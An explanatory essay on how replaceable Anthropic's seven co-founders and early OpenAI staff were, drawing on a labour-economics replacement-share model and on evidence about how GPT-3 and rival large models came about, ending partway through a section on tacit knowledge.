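# How replaceable were Anthropic's founders and early researchers?

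## The people who left OpenAI for Anthropic, and what replacing them means

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the language model Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in January 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees and investors valued it at over a trillion dollars.

This depended on those seven, and on the people who joined them in the first year, only to the extent that they were hard to replace, meaning that nobody else would have done the same work as well and as soon. Judging that requires estimating what would have happened if Anthropic had not been founded. The founding had little effect on the pace of AI, whatever else it did, if other people would have built much the same models by about the same date. But if nobody else could have, a handful of career decisions in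 late 2020 mattered a great deal.

### The founding group

*Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the seven and their current jobs. The table shows these alongside their earlier jobs.

| Co-founder | Post at OpenAI | Main work there | Role at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Led the GPT-2 and GPT-3 projects | Chief executive |
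| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Managed staff during GPT-2, then oversaw the safety and policy teams | President and chair of the board |
| Tom Brown | Engineer | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Chief compute officer |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant | Scaling laws | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher | Scaling laws | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Head of the interpretability team | Studied the inner workings of neural networks | Leads interpretability research |
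| Jack Clark | Policy director | Led the analysis of GPT-3's effects on society | Heads the Anthropic Institute, a think tank |

Dario Amodei was the most senior scientist among them. He writes in his own biography that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. Daniela Amodei, his younger sister, was a manager who had come to OpenAI from the payments company Stripe. Kaplan held a post at Johns Hopkins University while he worked with OpenAI. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven owned about 240 million Anthropic shares in autumn 2026, so their shareholdings don't show whose work the others thought hardest to replace.

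Some lists of Anthropic's founders have eight names. Guo, Ao and colleagues include Benjamin Mann in *Anthropic*, a company profile for Contrary Research. Mann helped build GPT-3 and now co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders", which makes seven. Dina (2026) quotes the footnote about Mann in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. In it, Anthropic says that he has been part of the company since its founding and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but that its other mentions of co-founders do not include him.

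The distinction is legal: the seven, unlike Mann, belong to the Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of shareholders' voting power. Anthropic's spokesperson still thought it fair to call Mann a co-founder. The distinction matters little for replaceability, since Mann did more of the hands-on building of GPT-3 than several of the seven did. By the prospectus's count, he is one of the early staff, the people who joined Anthropic in 2021 but were not co-founders.

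### From December 2020 to May 2021

OpenAI's employees learned at a meeting in December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure publicly on 29 December and said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" planned a project with less product development and more research. Clark and Olah announced their own departures on Twitter. According to *Anthropic*, The Information's organisation chart of the company, all seven co-founders had left OpenAI by the end of 2020. They incorporated Anthropic in January 2021 and raised $124 million in May.

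Others followed later. Readers of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online forum thread begun that December, used announcements and LinkedIn profiles to work out who had left and when. Nicholas Joseph appeared to have left in January and Amanda Askell in February.

Counts of the whole group vary. Guo and colleagues count 14 people besides Dario Amodei who eventually left OpenAI for Anthropic. They call all 14 researchers, though Daniela Amodei is one of them. Excluding the six other co-founders leaves eight early staff from OpenAI, of whom six are easy to name: Mann, Joseph, Askell, Tom Henighan, Danny Hernandez and Kamal Ndousse. A narrower count, of people who left during 2020, gives eleven, including both Amodeis. The counts probably differ because they end at different dates, and fifteen, which includes Dario, is the better figure for how many people OpenAI lost to Anthropic.

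That figure does not cover all of OpenAI's losses that winter. Paul Christiano, who led the team working on alignment (making models act as people intend), also left but did not join Anthropic. None of the seven people then on that team joined Anthropic either, although both Amodeis had overseen or advised its work. Jacob Jackson, another employee, left to work on his own project. The founding of Anthropic was therefore only one of the shocks behind any change in OpenAI's research in 2021.

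### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

The group's reputation rested largely on two pieces of work. One was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns, which made it about ten times the size of earlier models of the same type. After pre-training, the large first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training.

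Pre-training on this scale takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train models and run experiments. GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would take a machine performing a million billion operations per second about ten years. The largest version of GPT-2 needed roughly a hundredth as much compute.

A laboratory needs a reason to spend so much on one model, and the scaling laws supplied it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that is high when a model predicts text badly. The loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. In symbols, where X is any one of these quantities and the others do not hold the model back,

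L ∝ X^(−α)

so that every tenfold increase in X multiplies the loss L by the same factor, 10^(−α), wherever on the curve one starts. A researcher can therefore fit the curve on small, cheap models and read off roughly what a very large one will achieve. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the exact depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. The best use of a fixed compute budget, on their results, was to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and to stop well before it had finished improving. Kaplan and McCandlish then predicted that a giant model would go on gaining, and the laws guided OpenAI's choices of model size and data for GPT-3.

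The scaling-laws paper had ten authors, and five of them went to Anthropic: Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research, and Brown, Henighan and Dario Amodei. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and eight of them joined Anthropic in its first months: Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Clark, Mann, Henighan and Askell. Olah and Daniela Amodei were not among the 31.

A headcount understates the eight's contribution, because Amodei designed and led the research, and he, Brown and Mann were three of the four people who ran the pre-training experiments. But much of what made GPT-3 work came from people outside the group. Alec Radford first showed that language models can learn from a few examples, Scott Gray wrote the fast low-level code for the chips, and Ilya Sutskever, who shared the direction of OpenAI's research with Amodei, argued early for scaling up such models. These credits record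 who did the work, but they are weaker evidence of who else could have done it.

### Three questions about replacement

People who call the founders replaceable or irreplaceable may be talking about whether OpenAI could fill their jobs, whether others could have achieved what Anthropic did, or whether the whole field would be as large without them, and the answers could differ.

Within weeks, OpenAI had people in charge of some of the important duties. In the announcement of Amodei's departure, it also gave Mira Murati, who had led the launch of its first commercial product, a new post as senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the job. Jan Leike joined soon afterwards to lead the alignment team. OpenAI's later models are a better test of whether the work went on as well as before than these appointments are, because an employer can nearly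 always fill a post, and a company announcing the loss of its head of research has good reason to sound untroubled.

Someone who was easy to replace at OpenAI can still have been hard to replace at Anthropic, because the work was different. Brown and Mann had colleagues, code and a large computing cluster at OpenAI, but at Anthropic they had to help build a laboratory from nothing while others raised the money for it. Plenty of people who could have kept OpenAI's project running might have been unable or unwilling to start a rival. If another team would have produced an equally good model two years later, the founders were replaceable in the long run, but they still brought the model about two years sooner.

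When researchers move from one laboratory to another, the move does not by itself change the total amount of labour in the field. If the first laboratory replaces them by hiring from a competitor, the competitor then has the vacancies. This continues until some employer either leaves a post empty or enlarges the field by hiring someone who would otherwise have worked outside it, such as a physicist or a software engineer in finance.

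Economists' reasoning about this turns on the replacement share, the fraction of lost labour made up by people who would not otherwise have worked in the field. Write it as r, and say for illustration that r is 0.6. When fifteen people move from one AI laboratory to another, newcomers fill nine of the fifteen gaps and the field grows:

change in total = +15r = +9

Had the same fifteen given up AI altogether, newcomers would again have filled nine gaps, but the field would have shrunk:

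change in total = −15(1 − r) = −6

The more plentiful newcomers were, the less the field would have lost if the founders had quit AI, and the more it gained from their move to Anthropic, because OpenAI could replace them. Anyone who argues that the founders were replaceable therefore has to say whether the alternative was quitting AI or staying at OpenAI before drawing conclusions about whether they sped AI up.

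These sums count each newcomer as equal to the person who left. They also omit the extra people Anthropic hired with the money it raised, some of whom may have been new to the field. Kaplan is hard to count too, because he had been a consultant with a university post. If he gave Anthropic more hours than he had given OpenAI, the field gained the extra hours without anyone being hired in his place. Output can also change while the headcount stays the same. A second laboratory wastes labour by repeating work the first has already done, but it may also bring in new money for compute, or let people work on things their old employer would not have backed.

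### Researchers, engineers, managers and policy specialists

The group held four kinds of post, and replacement means something different for each.

Published research stays available after its author leaves. Anyone could read the scaling-laws paper after January 2020, and OpenAI's remaining staff had seen the work up close. When Kaplan and McCandlish left, OpenAI lost whatever they would have found next. The natural measure of that loss is how many months later somebody else would have found the same thing. That delay is short where many people are working on a problem, but it could be long in a specialty such as Olah's if few others had taken it up.

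Engineers also leave their code behind, but some of their skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work rather than by reading papers. A long training run can fail in many ways, and it helps to have someone who has seen it happen. Of the seven people who built GPT-3's models and training infrastructure, Brown, Mann and Dario Amodei went to Anthropic, while Prafulla Dhariwal, Nick Ryder, Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu did not. The overlap in their knowledge would have reduced the loss to OpenAI, but a new laboratory has no such team to begin with, so an engineer can be worth more there than at the laboratory that trained them.

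Amodei's successor could take over his meetings and budgets at once, but the trust of his staff and his judgement about which projects deserved compute were harder to pass on. He was also still doing technical work, so OpenAI needed both a manager and a researcher to replace him. Many colleagues followed him, and their leaving together may have made them harder to replace. Part of a team's productivity may be team-specific capital, which exists only while particular people work together. If so, an employer could replace every departing member with someone equally able and still have a weaker team, at least for a while.

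Policy jobs draw on a different pool of candidates, and a vacancy there has little direct effect on how good the next model is. On GPT-3, Clark led the study of the model's biases, possible misuse and wider effects, and advised five colleagues, of whom only Askell also went to Anthropic. His departure may have changed how OpenAI weighed the release of a model, but it took nobody away from capabilities work, the research and engineering meant to make models more capable. Most of Daniela Amodei's work was also outside capabilities. Counting the departures of 2020 and 2021 as the loss of fifteen builders of large models therefore overstates how many such people OpenAI lost.

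## The view that others would have done the same work

The case that Anthropic's founders were replaceable starts with how much research was already public. By the end of 2020, any laboratory could read the scaling-laws and GPT-3 papers. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, and Google had plenty of its own computing hardware.

The jobs also paid well, and the work appealed to physicists, mathematicians and software engineers who had other careers open to them, so a laboratory with a vacancy could expect good applicants. Google, Microsoft and Facebook could all afford to hire them. On this view, if the founders had not started Anthropic, other people would have trained models much like Claude, perhaps some months later. Several organisations outside OpenAI trained models similar in size to GPT-3 within eighteen months of its release.

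This view can be right even if the founders were exceptional, as long as the next-best people were nearly as good and ready to do the work soon.

### From career advice to labour economics

The reasoning comes from an older debate about careers. In the early 2010s, replaceability was one of the first ideas of 80,000 Hours, a British organisation that advises people on how to do good through their work. Its *Just what is making a difference* uses the example of an imagined car crash in which paramedics are about to treat the reader's injured mother. The reader shoves them aside and gives first aid, which saves her life but damages her spine. The paramedics would have saved her without the damage. The reader has directly saved a life but still made things worse, because the effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

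Similarly, when competition for a job is fierce, the runner-up would do it almost as well, so taking the job makes very little difference. 80,000 Hours made an exception for people with unusual talents.

80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* considers industries that do harm, which is closer to the case of people who worry that they are speeding up AI. Someone who turns down a job in investment banking does not make banking any smaller, because another applicant takes the job. The post concludes that taking the job does some harm, but less than it first appears to.

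It also noted that the applicant who takes the banking job gives up another one, which a third person then takes, and so on. Todd (2012), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, called this the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* and argued that comparing a worker with their immediate replacement is too simple and that one has to follow the whole chain.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) illustrates the simple comparison with Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. The person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she worsens climate change only to the extent that the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement.

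These examples don't show where the chain ends. MacAskill and Todd therefore asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan how many more jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers for them. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) puts the number between zero and one, depending on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay.

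An extra worker pushes pay down very slightly. Some employers then hire more people, and some workers leave for other fields. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had a good reply to the objection that nobody would react to a single extra worker. If a thousand extra workers would change the number of jobs, then one extra worker has, on average, a thousandth of that effect. Usually one more worker changes nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to change its plans.

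The estimates differed widely between occupations:

- close to zero where licences or training places cap the number of jobs, as in medical school
- below a half in banking and consultancy, because workers can easily go elsewhere
- between a half and one in charities, where many staff would stay even if pay fell
- close to one at employers such as GiveWell, a charity evaluator that struggled to find people who met its criteria.

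A year later, 80,000 Hours itself gave replaceability less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), partly on the grounds that employers often leave skilled posts empty.

### Deriving the replacement share

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan asked what happens when somebody joins a field, while the replacement share, r, describes what happens when somebody leaves. The two are closely related because if each arrival adds 1 − r jobs, each departure removes 1 − r.

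To derive r, suppose that L people work in a field and that pay has settled at the level where the number of people willing to work equals the number employers want. Two quantities describe how each side responds to pay:

- s, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which the number of able workers rises when pay rises by one percent.
- d, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which the number of workers employers want falls when pay rises by one percent.

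Now n people leave. Employers compete for those who remain, and pay rises by some small fraction p. The higher pay attracts newcomers and also persuades some employers to do without:

newcomers = s × p × L

posts given up = d × p × L

Pay stops rising once newcomers and abandoned posts together account for all n departures:

s × p × L + d × p × L = n

p = n / (L × (s + d))

Putting this value of p into the expression for newcomers and dividing by n gives

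r = s / (s + d)

The size of the field cancels out. Kuhn uses the same fraction in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, but as part of an argument against relying on replaceability at all.

The formula also applies to a new employer. A company that opens n posts creates the same shortage of workers as n departures would, so newcomers fill a share r of that shortage and other employers are left with the rest.

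If a new company opens 40 posts in a field of 1,000 people, with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1.5, pay rises by 40 / (1,000 × 2), or 2%. The higher pay attracts 1% more workers, or 10 people, and leads existing employers to employ 3% fewer, or 30. The company fills its 40 posts, but the field grows by only 10 people. If the supply elasticity is 3 instead, pay rises by 0.9%, about 27 people join the field and other employers lose about 13.

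| Supply and demand | r | Newcomers | Lost by other employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply: nobody new can do the work at any pay (s = 0) | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| s = 0.5, d = 1.5 | 1/4 | 10 | 30 |
| s equal to d | 1/2 | 20 | 20 |
| s = 3, d = 1.5 | 2/3 | 27 | 13 |
| Unlimited supply at the going rate (s infinite) | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Employers want a fixed number of people at any pay (d = 0) | 1 | 40 | 0 |
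| Employers take everyone able at the going rate but refuse to pay more (d infinite) | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last two rows are the least intuitive. Employers who will pay whatever it takes to maintain their headcount have to recruit from outside, so r is high even if few outsiders want the jobs. If employers refuse to raise pay, they attract nobody new and shrink when a rival opens.

AI laboratories were probably closer to the employers who will pay any wage. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suspected that demand for skilled people is fairly inelastic wherever they are the main input, because employers have few substitutes for them. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd thought that one more worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs in ordinary markets, which also puts r between 0.2 and 0.8.

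The answer also depends on the time horizon. A physicist needs time to learn to train language models, so the supply elasticity could easily be 0.5 in the first year and 3 after several years. In that case, a new laboratory would mostly take people from its rivals at first and enlarge the field later.

### How much labour the founding added

Applying this to Anthropic takes two more numbers. One is K, the number of posts Anthropic opened minus the number other employers would have opened had it not existed, for instance because the same investors would have backed another laboratory. The other is A, the number of its founders and early staff who would otherwise have left frontier work, meaning work on the most capable models of the time. The change in the number of people doing frontier work is then

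change = A + r × (K − A)

Someone who was going to leave OpenAI for a university anyway can fill a post at Anthropic without taking a worker from any other laboratory, so each such person counts as one full addition to the field. The remaining K − A posts draw newcomers into the field at the usual rate. If all fifteen people who left OpenAI for Anthropic would otherwise have quit AI, and Anthropic had opened only those fifteen posts, the field would have been fifteen people larger than it would have been without Anthropic, whatever the value of r.

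With K at 40, again purely for illustration, the results are:

| Number who would otherwise have left frontier work (A) | Change if r = 1/4 | Change if r = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +27 |
| 5 | +14 | +28 |
| 15 | +21 | +32 |

The founders' alternative plans affect the total much more when new workers are scarce. Between the top and bottom rows, the total roughly doubles from 10 to 21 if workers are scarce, but rises by only about a fifth if they are plentiful.

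The table also shows a weakness in the replaceability view. Its supporters stress that many able people wanted these jobs, but the figures in the table are largest when labour is abundant. To conclude that the founding changed little, supporters also need K to be small, which means that somebody else would have opened most of those posts, with the money that Anthropic raised or with other money. If K and A are both zero, the founding added nobody.

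People also differ in how much they get done. Let m be the output of one of the A people who would have left, and q the output of a newcomer, both measured against an average experienced researcher:

change in effective labour = m × A + q × r × (K − A)

The value of q can include the delay before a newcomer becomes useful. Over two years, a newcomer who needs six months to become useful and then works at 80% of the usual rate does 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, of a researcher's work. If A is 5, r is 1/4 and m is 1, lowering q to 0.6 reduces the gain from about 14 people to about 10. If the five who would have left were each worth three ordinary researchers, the gain rises to about 20.

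In this sum, a founder's exceptional ability counts only if that founder would otherwise have left frontier AI research. If Kaplan would otherwise have stayed with OpenAI, the field would have had his work either way. If someone got more or less done at Anthropic than they would have at OpenAI, that difference would have to be counted separately.

Very little of this has been measured. The number of people who moved from OpenAI and the size of Anthropic's fundraising are fairly well known. A depends on plans that people may never have written down, and K depends on what investors and rival laboratories would have done. People inside the companies, at least, could in principle observe how newcomers performed, but the elasticities are much harder to estimate. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought it implausible that a job seeker would ever find a study of the particular market they were facing, and estimates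 vary widely even for well-studied occupations. One study put the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, those figures would put r anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72. This range is a reason to be wary of precise estimates for Anthropic, although hospitals differ from AI laboratories and supply to one employer differs from supply to a whole field.

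### Who has made the argument about AI

Some writers on AI safety forums object when critics judge Anthropic without considering what would have happened had it never existed. They say OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have been at the frontier, so the fair comparison is with a world that those two led. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how fast the two would have moved without a third competitor. One writer who makes the point remains unsure whether Anthropic has done more good than harm.

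The reasoning may predate Anthropic's founding. One critic of Anthropic says Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI believed that another company would soon scale up GPT if they did not. This is an opponent's account of the team's motives, and the opponent thinks the prediction was wrong. The journalist Karen Hao also thinks it was wrong. Her history of OpenAI, as quoted by Wink (2025), calls what the company did "the opposite of inevitable".

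Whether the team was right about GPT-3 does not settle how replaceable its members were at Anthropic. Before GPT-3, a rival would have had to bet a great deal of money on an idea that many researchers doubted. By 2021 the results were public and the bet looked much safer. The same people could have been hard to replace in 2019 and much easier to replace in 2021, partly because of what they had published.

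Amodei has since written in similar terms, calling humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that the company's founding thesis began from the premise that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-focused laboratories reached the frontier. But even an inevitable technology can arrive ten years later than it might have. People who build a technology they consider dangerous also have an obvious motive to believe that others would have built it anyway, though that doesn't prove them wrong.

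A more specific version concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano developed it at OpenAI with Amodei, Brown and others, and it later helped to make ChatGPT useful. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing in part that as RLHF grew more important, it became "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have done it, meaning that several groups each had enough reason to do it. In a reply under the post, he said he thought John Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good. Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, was a specialist in reinforcement learning who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded.

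Naming a substitute makes the claim much easier to check. Readers can look up what Schulman was working on, whether the team had the compute, and how long a similar project took them. The claim that *somebody* would have done it gives them nothing to check, and it excuses almost anything. The AI company Conjecture makes roughly this second complaint. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* lists the idea that advancing capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same as "Dangerous argument 1", and holds that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify such work.

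### When workers are not interchangeable

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's model assumes that everyone in the market is about equally skilled, which is often close enough to true for junior posts. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected the assumption to fail more often as people advance and specialise, and advised dropping the supply-and-demand model for very specialised jobs. Someone who knows how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing more naturally belongs in that very specialised category.

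In its early advice, 80,000 Hours inferred from fierce competition that the runner-up must be nearly as good as the winner. Whether that follows depends on how ability is spread among the applicants. If it follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as more people apply, from about half a standard deviation with ten applicants to about 0.3 with a thousand. If productivity instead follows a power law, in which a few people produce many times more than the rest, the ratio between the top two does not shrink. For example, if the share of people who produce more than x falls as 1/x², the best applicant is typically about 1.4 times as productive as the runner-up, whether ten people apply or a thousand.

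Nobody has measured which of these describes researchers who build large models. Employers also have to recognise the best applicant, and 80,000 Hours guessed in its post on banking that the choice among top candidates is close to random. If so, the person hired may be no better than the runner-up, and replacing that person would make less difference than the spread of ability suggests.

The argument also has a difficulty specific to founders. When Brown left OpenAI, OpenAI could hire someone to replace him. But if the Amodeis had decided not to start Anthropic, there would have been no vacancy for anyone else to fill. For the argument to cover the founding, another group would have had to decide to start a laboratory, persuade investors and recruit a team at about the same time.

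Forum writers disagree about whether another laboratory would have appeared without Anthropic. Some say that xAI, Elon Musk's company, and Inflection, a start-up that built a chatbot called Pi, would have appeared anyway once ChatGPT had shown how much money there was to make. Others reply that these companies started only because the split between OpenAI and Anthropic had already set off a race. The dates don't fit either argument very well. Inflection started in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so investors were willing to back another new laboratory before they had seen ChatGPT's success. But Anthropic had been operating for a year by then, and investors could already see its example.

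## The view that few others could have done it

Replaceability arguments assume that when one person turns down a job, somebody else takes it. Kuhn thinks this is wrong for firms that practise what he calls threshold hiring, which means hiring everyone who meets a set standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm that he says expands as fast as it can find people able to do the work, so a good candidate who declines its offer is not replaced.

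Kuhn suggests two reasons why a firm so short of staff doesn't spend more on recruiting. Higher pay might attract few extra people because technical skills are so scarce, and firms with high profit margins can go on allocating money badly for a long time. His evidence is his own experience in software and finance, and he calls it highly anecdotal.

In the formula for the replacement share, threshold hiring is the case where the elasticity of demand is infinite and r is zero. A commenter named Paul objected that somebody must have set the threshold. A firm gains by hiring anyone who brings in more money than they cost, and how much a trader brings in depends on how crowded the industry is. The bar should therefore rise slowly as people enter finance and fall as they leave. The bar looks fixed from inside the firm, but over the years each departure lets in someone who would have narrowly missed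 it. That seems right, and it puts r above zero, but it also means the replacements are people the firm would once have rejected.

In his more modest 2015 revision for 80,000 Hours, Todd still thought that people usually make less difference in a job than they appear to, but he said the argument doesn't show how much less. Even if the true effect of a very harmful job were half its apparent effect, it could still be a great deal of harm. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that hiring was very hard, which suggested to Todd that the best candidate is often much better than the next. He apologised for earlier, simpler versions of the argument, which he feared had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

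A scarcity of people who could do this work doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's founding sped up AI, because when such people are scarce, a new company takes most of its staff from rivals. Scarcity matters far more if the founders would otherwise have refused to build large models at all, because nobody else would have done their work.

### How OpenAI came to build GPT-3

A critic of Anthropic made that comparison in a 2025 forum essay, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The critic asks what would have happened if Dario Amodei and his colleagues had looked at GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and decided that making bigger ones was too dangerous.

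Hao writes that GPT-1 attracted hardly any attention. Radford, who had led the work, wanted to try a larger model. Amodei wanted one too, but for his safety researchers, who were training AI systems on human preferences and needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about values. The two worked together on GPT-2.

In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last doubter among those at Microsoft considering an investment. The demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The critic infers that without GPT-2, OpenAI might never have had the money or computers for GPT-3.

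Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful of their kind. Amodei wanted to train a single model on all of them, at a time when researchers considered a project large if it used a few dozen. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued that smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and then hold the model back, so that it had a lead over its rivals. He got his way, and OpenAI gave the project 50–60% of its compute, according to a profile of him by Big Technology (2025).

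Other companies moved more slowly, even after GPT-3 came out:

- At Google, Jeff Dean, the head of research, urged his division to pool its compute and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT alarmed them.
- At Facebook, now Meta, researchers asked for the resources to build large language models. Their leaders weren't interested, so the researchers scraped together compute on their own initiative.
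- In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their existing research without dropping other projects. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there would have got $1 billion for a technology without a clear account of what it would be good for.

The critic concludes that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles to a product like ChatGPT, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then by competing with OpenAI from Anthropic. The critic also guesses that such a product arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

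### Reluctant executives and willing researchers

The guess covers everything OpenAI did, so only part of those years can be credited to the people who later founded Anthropic. By Hao's own account, Amodei had powerful allies. Sutskever was eager to test his belief in scaling up transformers. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted to take the biggest gamble available. If Amodei had left in 2019, all three would still have had reasons to build something like GPT-3.

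They might have built it later or smaller. Amodei was the one who insisted on all 10,000 chips, and the scaling laws gave the project's supporters an answer to its doubters. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, also says that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all began as safety projects. A company interested only in products would have had less reason to start them when OpenAI did. This is probably the critic's best evidence that the group contributed something its allies could not have.

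The stories about Google and Facebook are weaker evidence, because a company can have reluctant executives and still have enough researchers. At both companies, people asked for the resources to train a large model and did not get them. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reaches much the same conclusion. Google's laboratories and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and compute, but they had not yet realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably bigger models improve.

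The ability to talk an organisation into an expensive bet may itself be rare, and Amodei clearly had it. But once GPT-3 existed, a researcher at another company could argue for a similar bet by pointing to it, even without that ability.

DeepMind hardly hesitated over large language models. Rethink Priorities dates Gopher, a DeepMind model that outperformed GPT-3, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper and the same month that Amodei's departure became public. DeepMind had help from Geoffrey Irving, a research lead on OpenAI's safety side, who moved there in October 2019 and circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. He has since said that work on scaling them up began soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 gave it an "organizational push". Irving did not help found Anthropic, so at least one person outside the group could bring the idea to a rival and get it adopted.

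Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers, another organisation would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 about six months later. The 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months.

Another approach is to extend the trend in training compute and see when it reaches GPT-3's level. The average model would have reached it in June 2022, two years after GPT-3. But the largest models of any period often use about ten times the average, which moves the date to July 2020, only two months after GPT-3. A researcher who had trained large models guessed that the delay would have been about a year. One weighted average of the three estimates is 11 months, but they differ so much that the result depends more on the weights than on the data.

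These figures are well short of "at least a few years", but they are for a model, and the critic was guessing about a product. ChatGPT came out two and a half years after GPT-3, so even the laboratory that already had the model was slow to turn it into a popular product. A rival that matched GPT-3 six months late could have taken even longer to do so. The six-month estimate is also for a world without two papers, which is a smaller change than a world in which the group had never worked on language models. Some of the people who might have made the discovery next had learned about scaling from the group. A delay of several months to two years seems plausible for the model. The claim of a few years for the product is harder to support or rule out.

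### What had changed by 2021

Even if the critic is right about GPT-3, the same people may have been replaceable when they founded Anthropic, because by 2021 a researcher no longer needed unusual conviction to propose a model of that size.

The engineering was getting easier too. A model as large as GPT-3 does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to divide the work. They can give different chips different examples to learn from (data parallelism), put different layers of the network on different chips (pipeline parallelism), or split the calculations inside a single layer (tensor parallelism). In April 2021, researchers including some at Nvidia published a paper explaining how to combine all three across thousands of chips, along with free software called Megatron-LM. OpenAI had kept its training software private, so these researchers had to work out for themselves things that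 Amodei's team already knew. Meta later used Megatron-LM code to build its own copy of GPT-3.

The number of people interested in AI safety was also growing. *Gods and Demons* puts funding for AI safety research at more than $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, over twice the average of the previous seven years. The growing community "swelled Anthropic's ranks just as it restocked OpenAI's Safety clan". Recruits drawn in by that money could fill posts on a safety team, but few of them could have had experience with a training run like GPT-3's.

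The need for money is one reason to think the founders were hard to replace. One of the people who left with Amodei told Hao that the scaling laws had put them "on a clock", because the cost of training a frontier model would keep going up. Each year more people knew how to build such a model, but a new laboratory needed more money to try, so a researcher could become easier to replace while a founder who could raise the money did not.

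The second is what investors were willing to pay for. Amodei told them his team was good enough to train frontier models for a tenth of the usual cost. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and one of the first investors, told Big Technology that he had "essentially no data" at such an early stage and had to decide on the basis of the people. This shows that some well-informed investors thought the group unusual, but early investors in most industries judge the people, and Amodei's claim about cost was a sales pitch. Even if true, it makes the group irreplaceable only at a given budget, because a team that needed ten times as much compute could have built the same model if someone had paid for it.

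### Know-how that papers leave out

Even if the recipe was public, one reason people might still have needed those who wrote it is tacit knowledge. *Improving Tacit Knowledge Acquisition* (Simić, Olarte Martinez et al., 2025) traces the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

The idea can be made fairly exact for machine learning. Building a model from a paper involves a long list of decisions, some of which the paper settles and some of which it doesn't. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, define tacit knowledge as the decisions a reader cannot get right from the paper alone but could get right with enough other resources. They divide it into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins, according to what the reader would need:

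- **Relational** knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume readers know earlier work. A reader can recover it from the code of the papers they cite.
- **Somatic** knowledge comes from experience, such as judging from a training log whether the code is working. A reader has to run the program and watch what happens.
- **Collective** knowledge consists of a community's habits, such as standard ways of preparing data. A reader can work these out only by comparing many projects.

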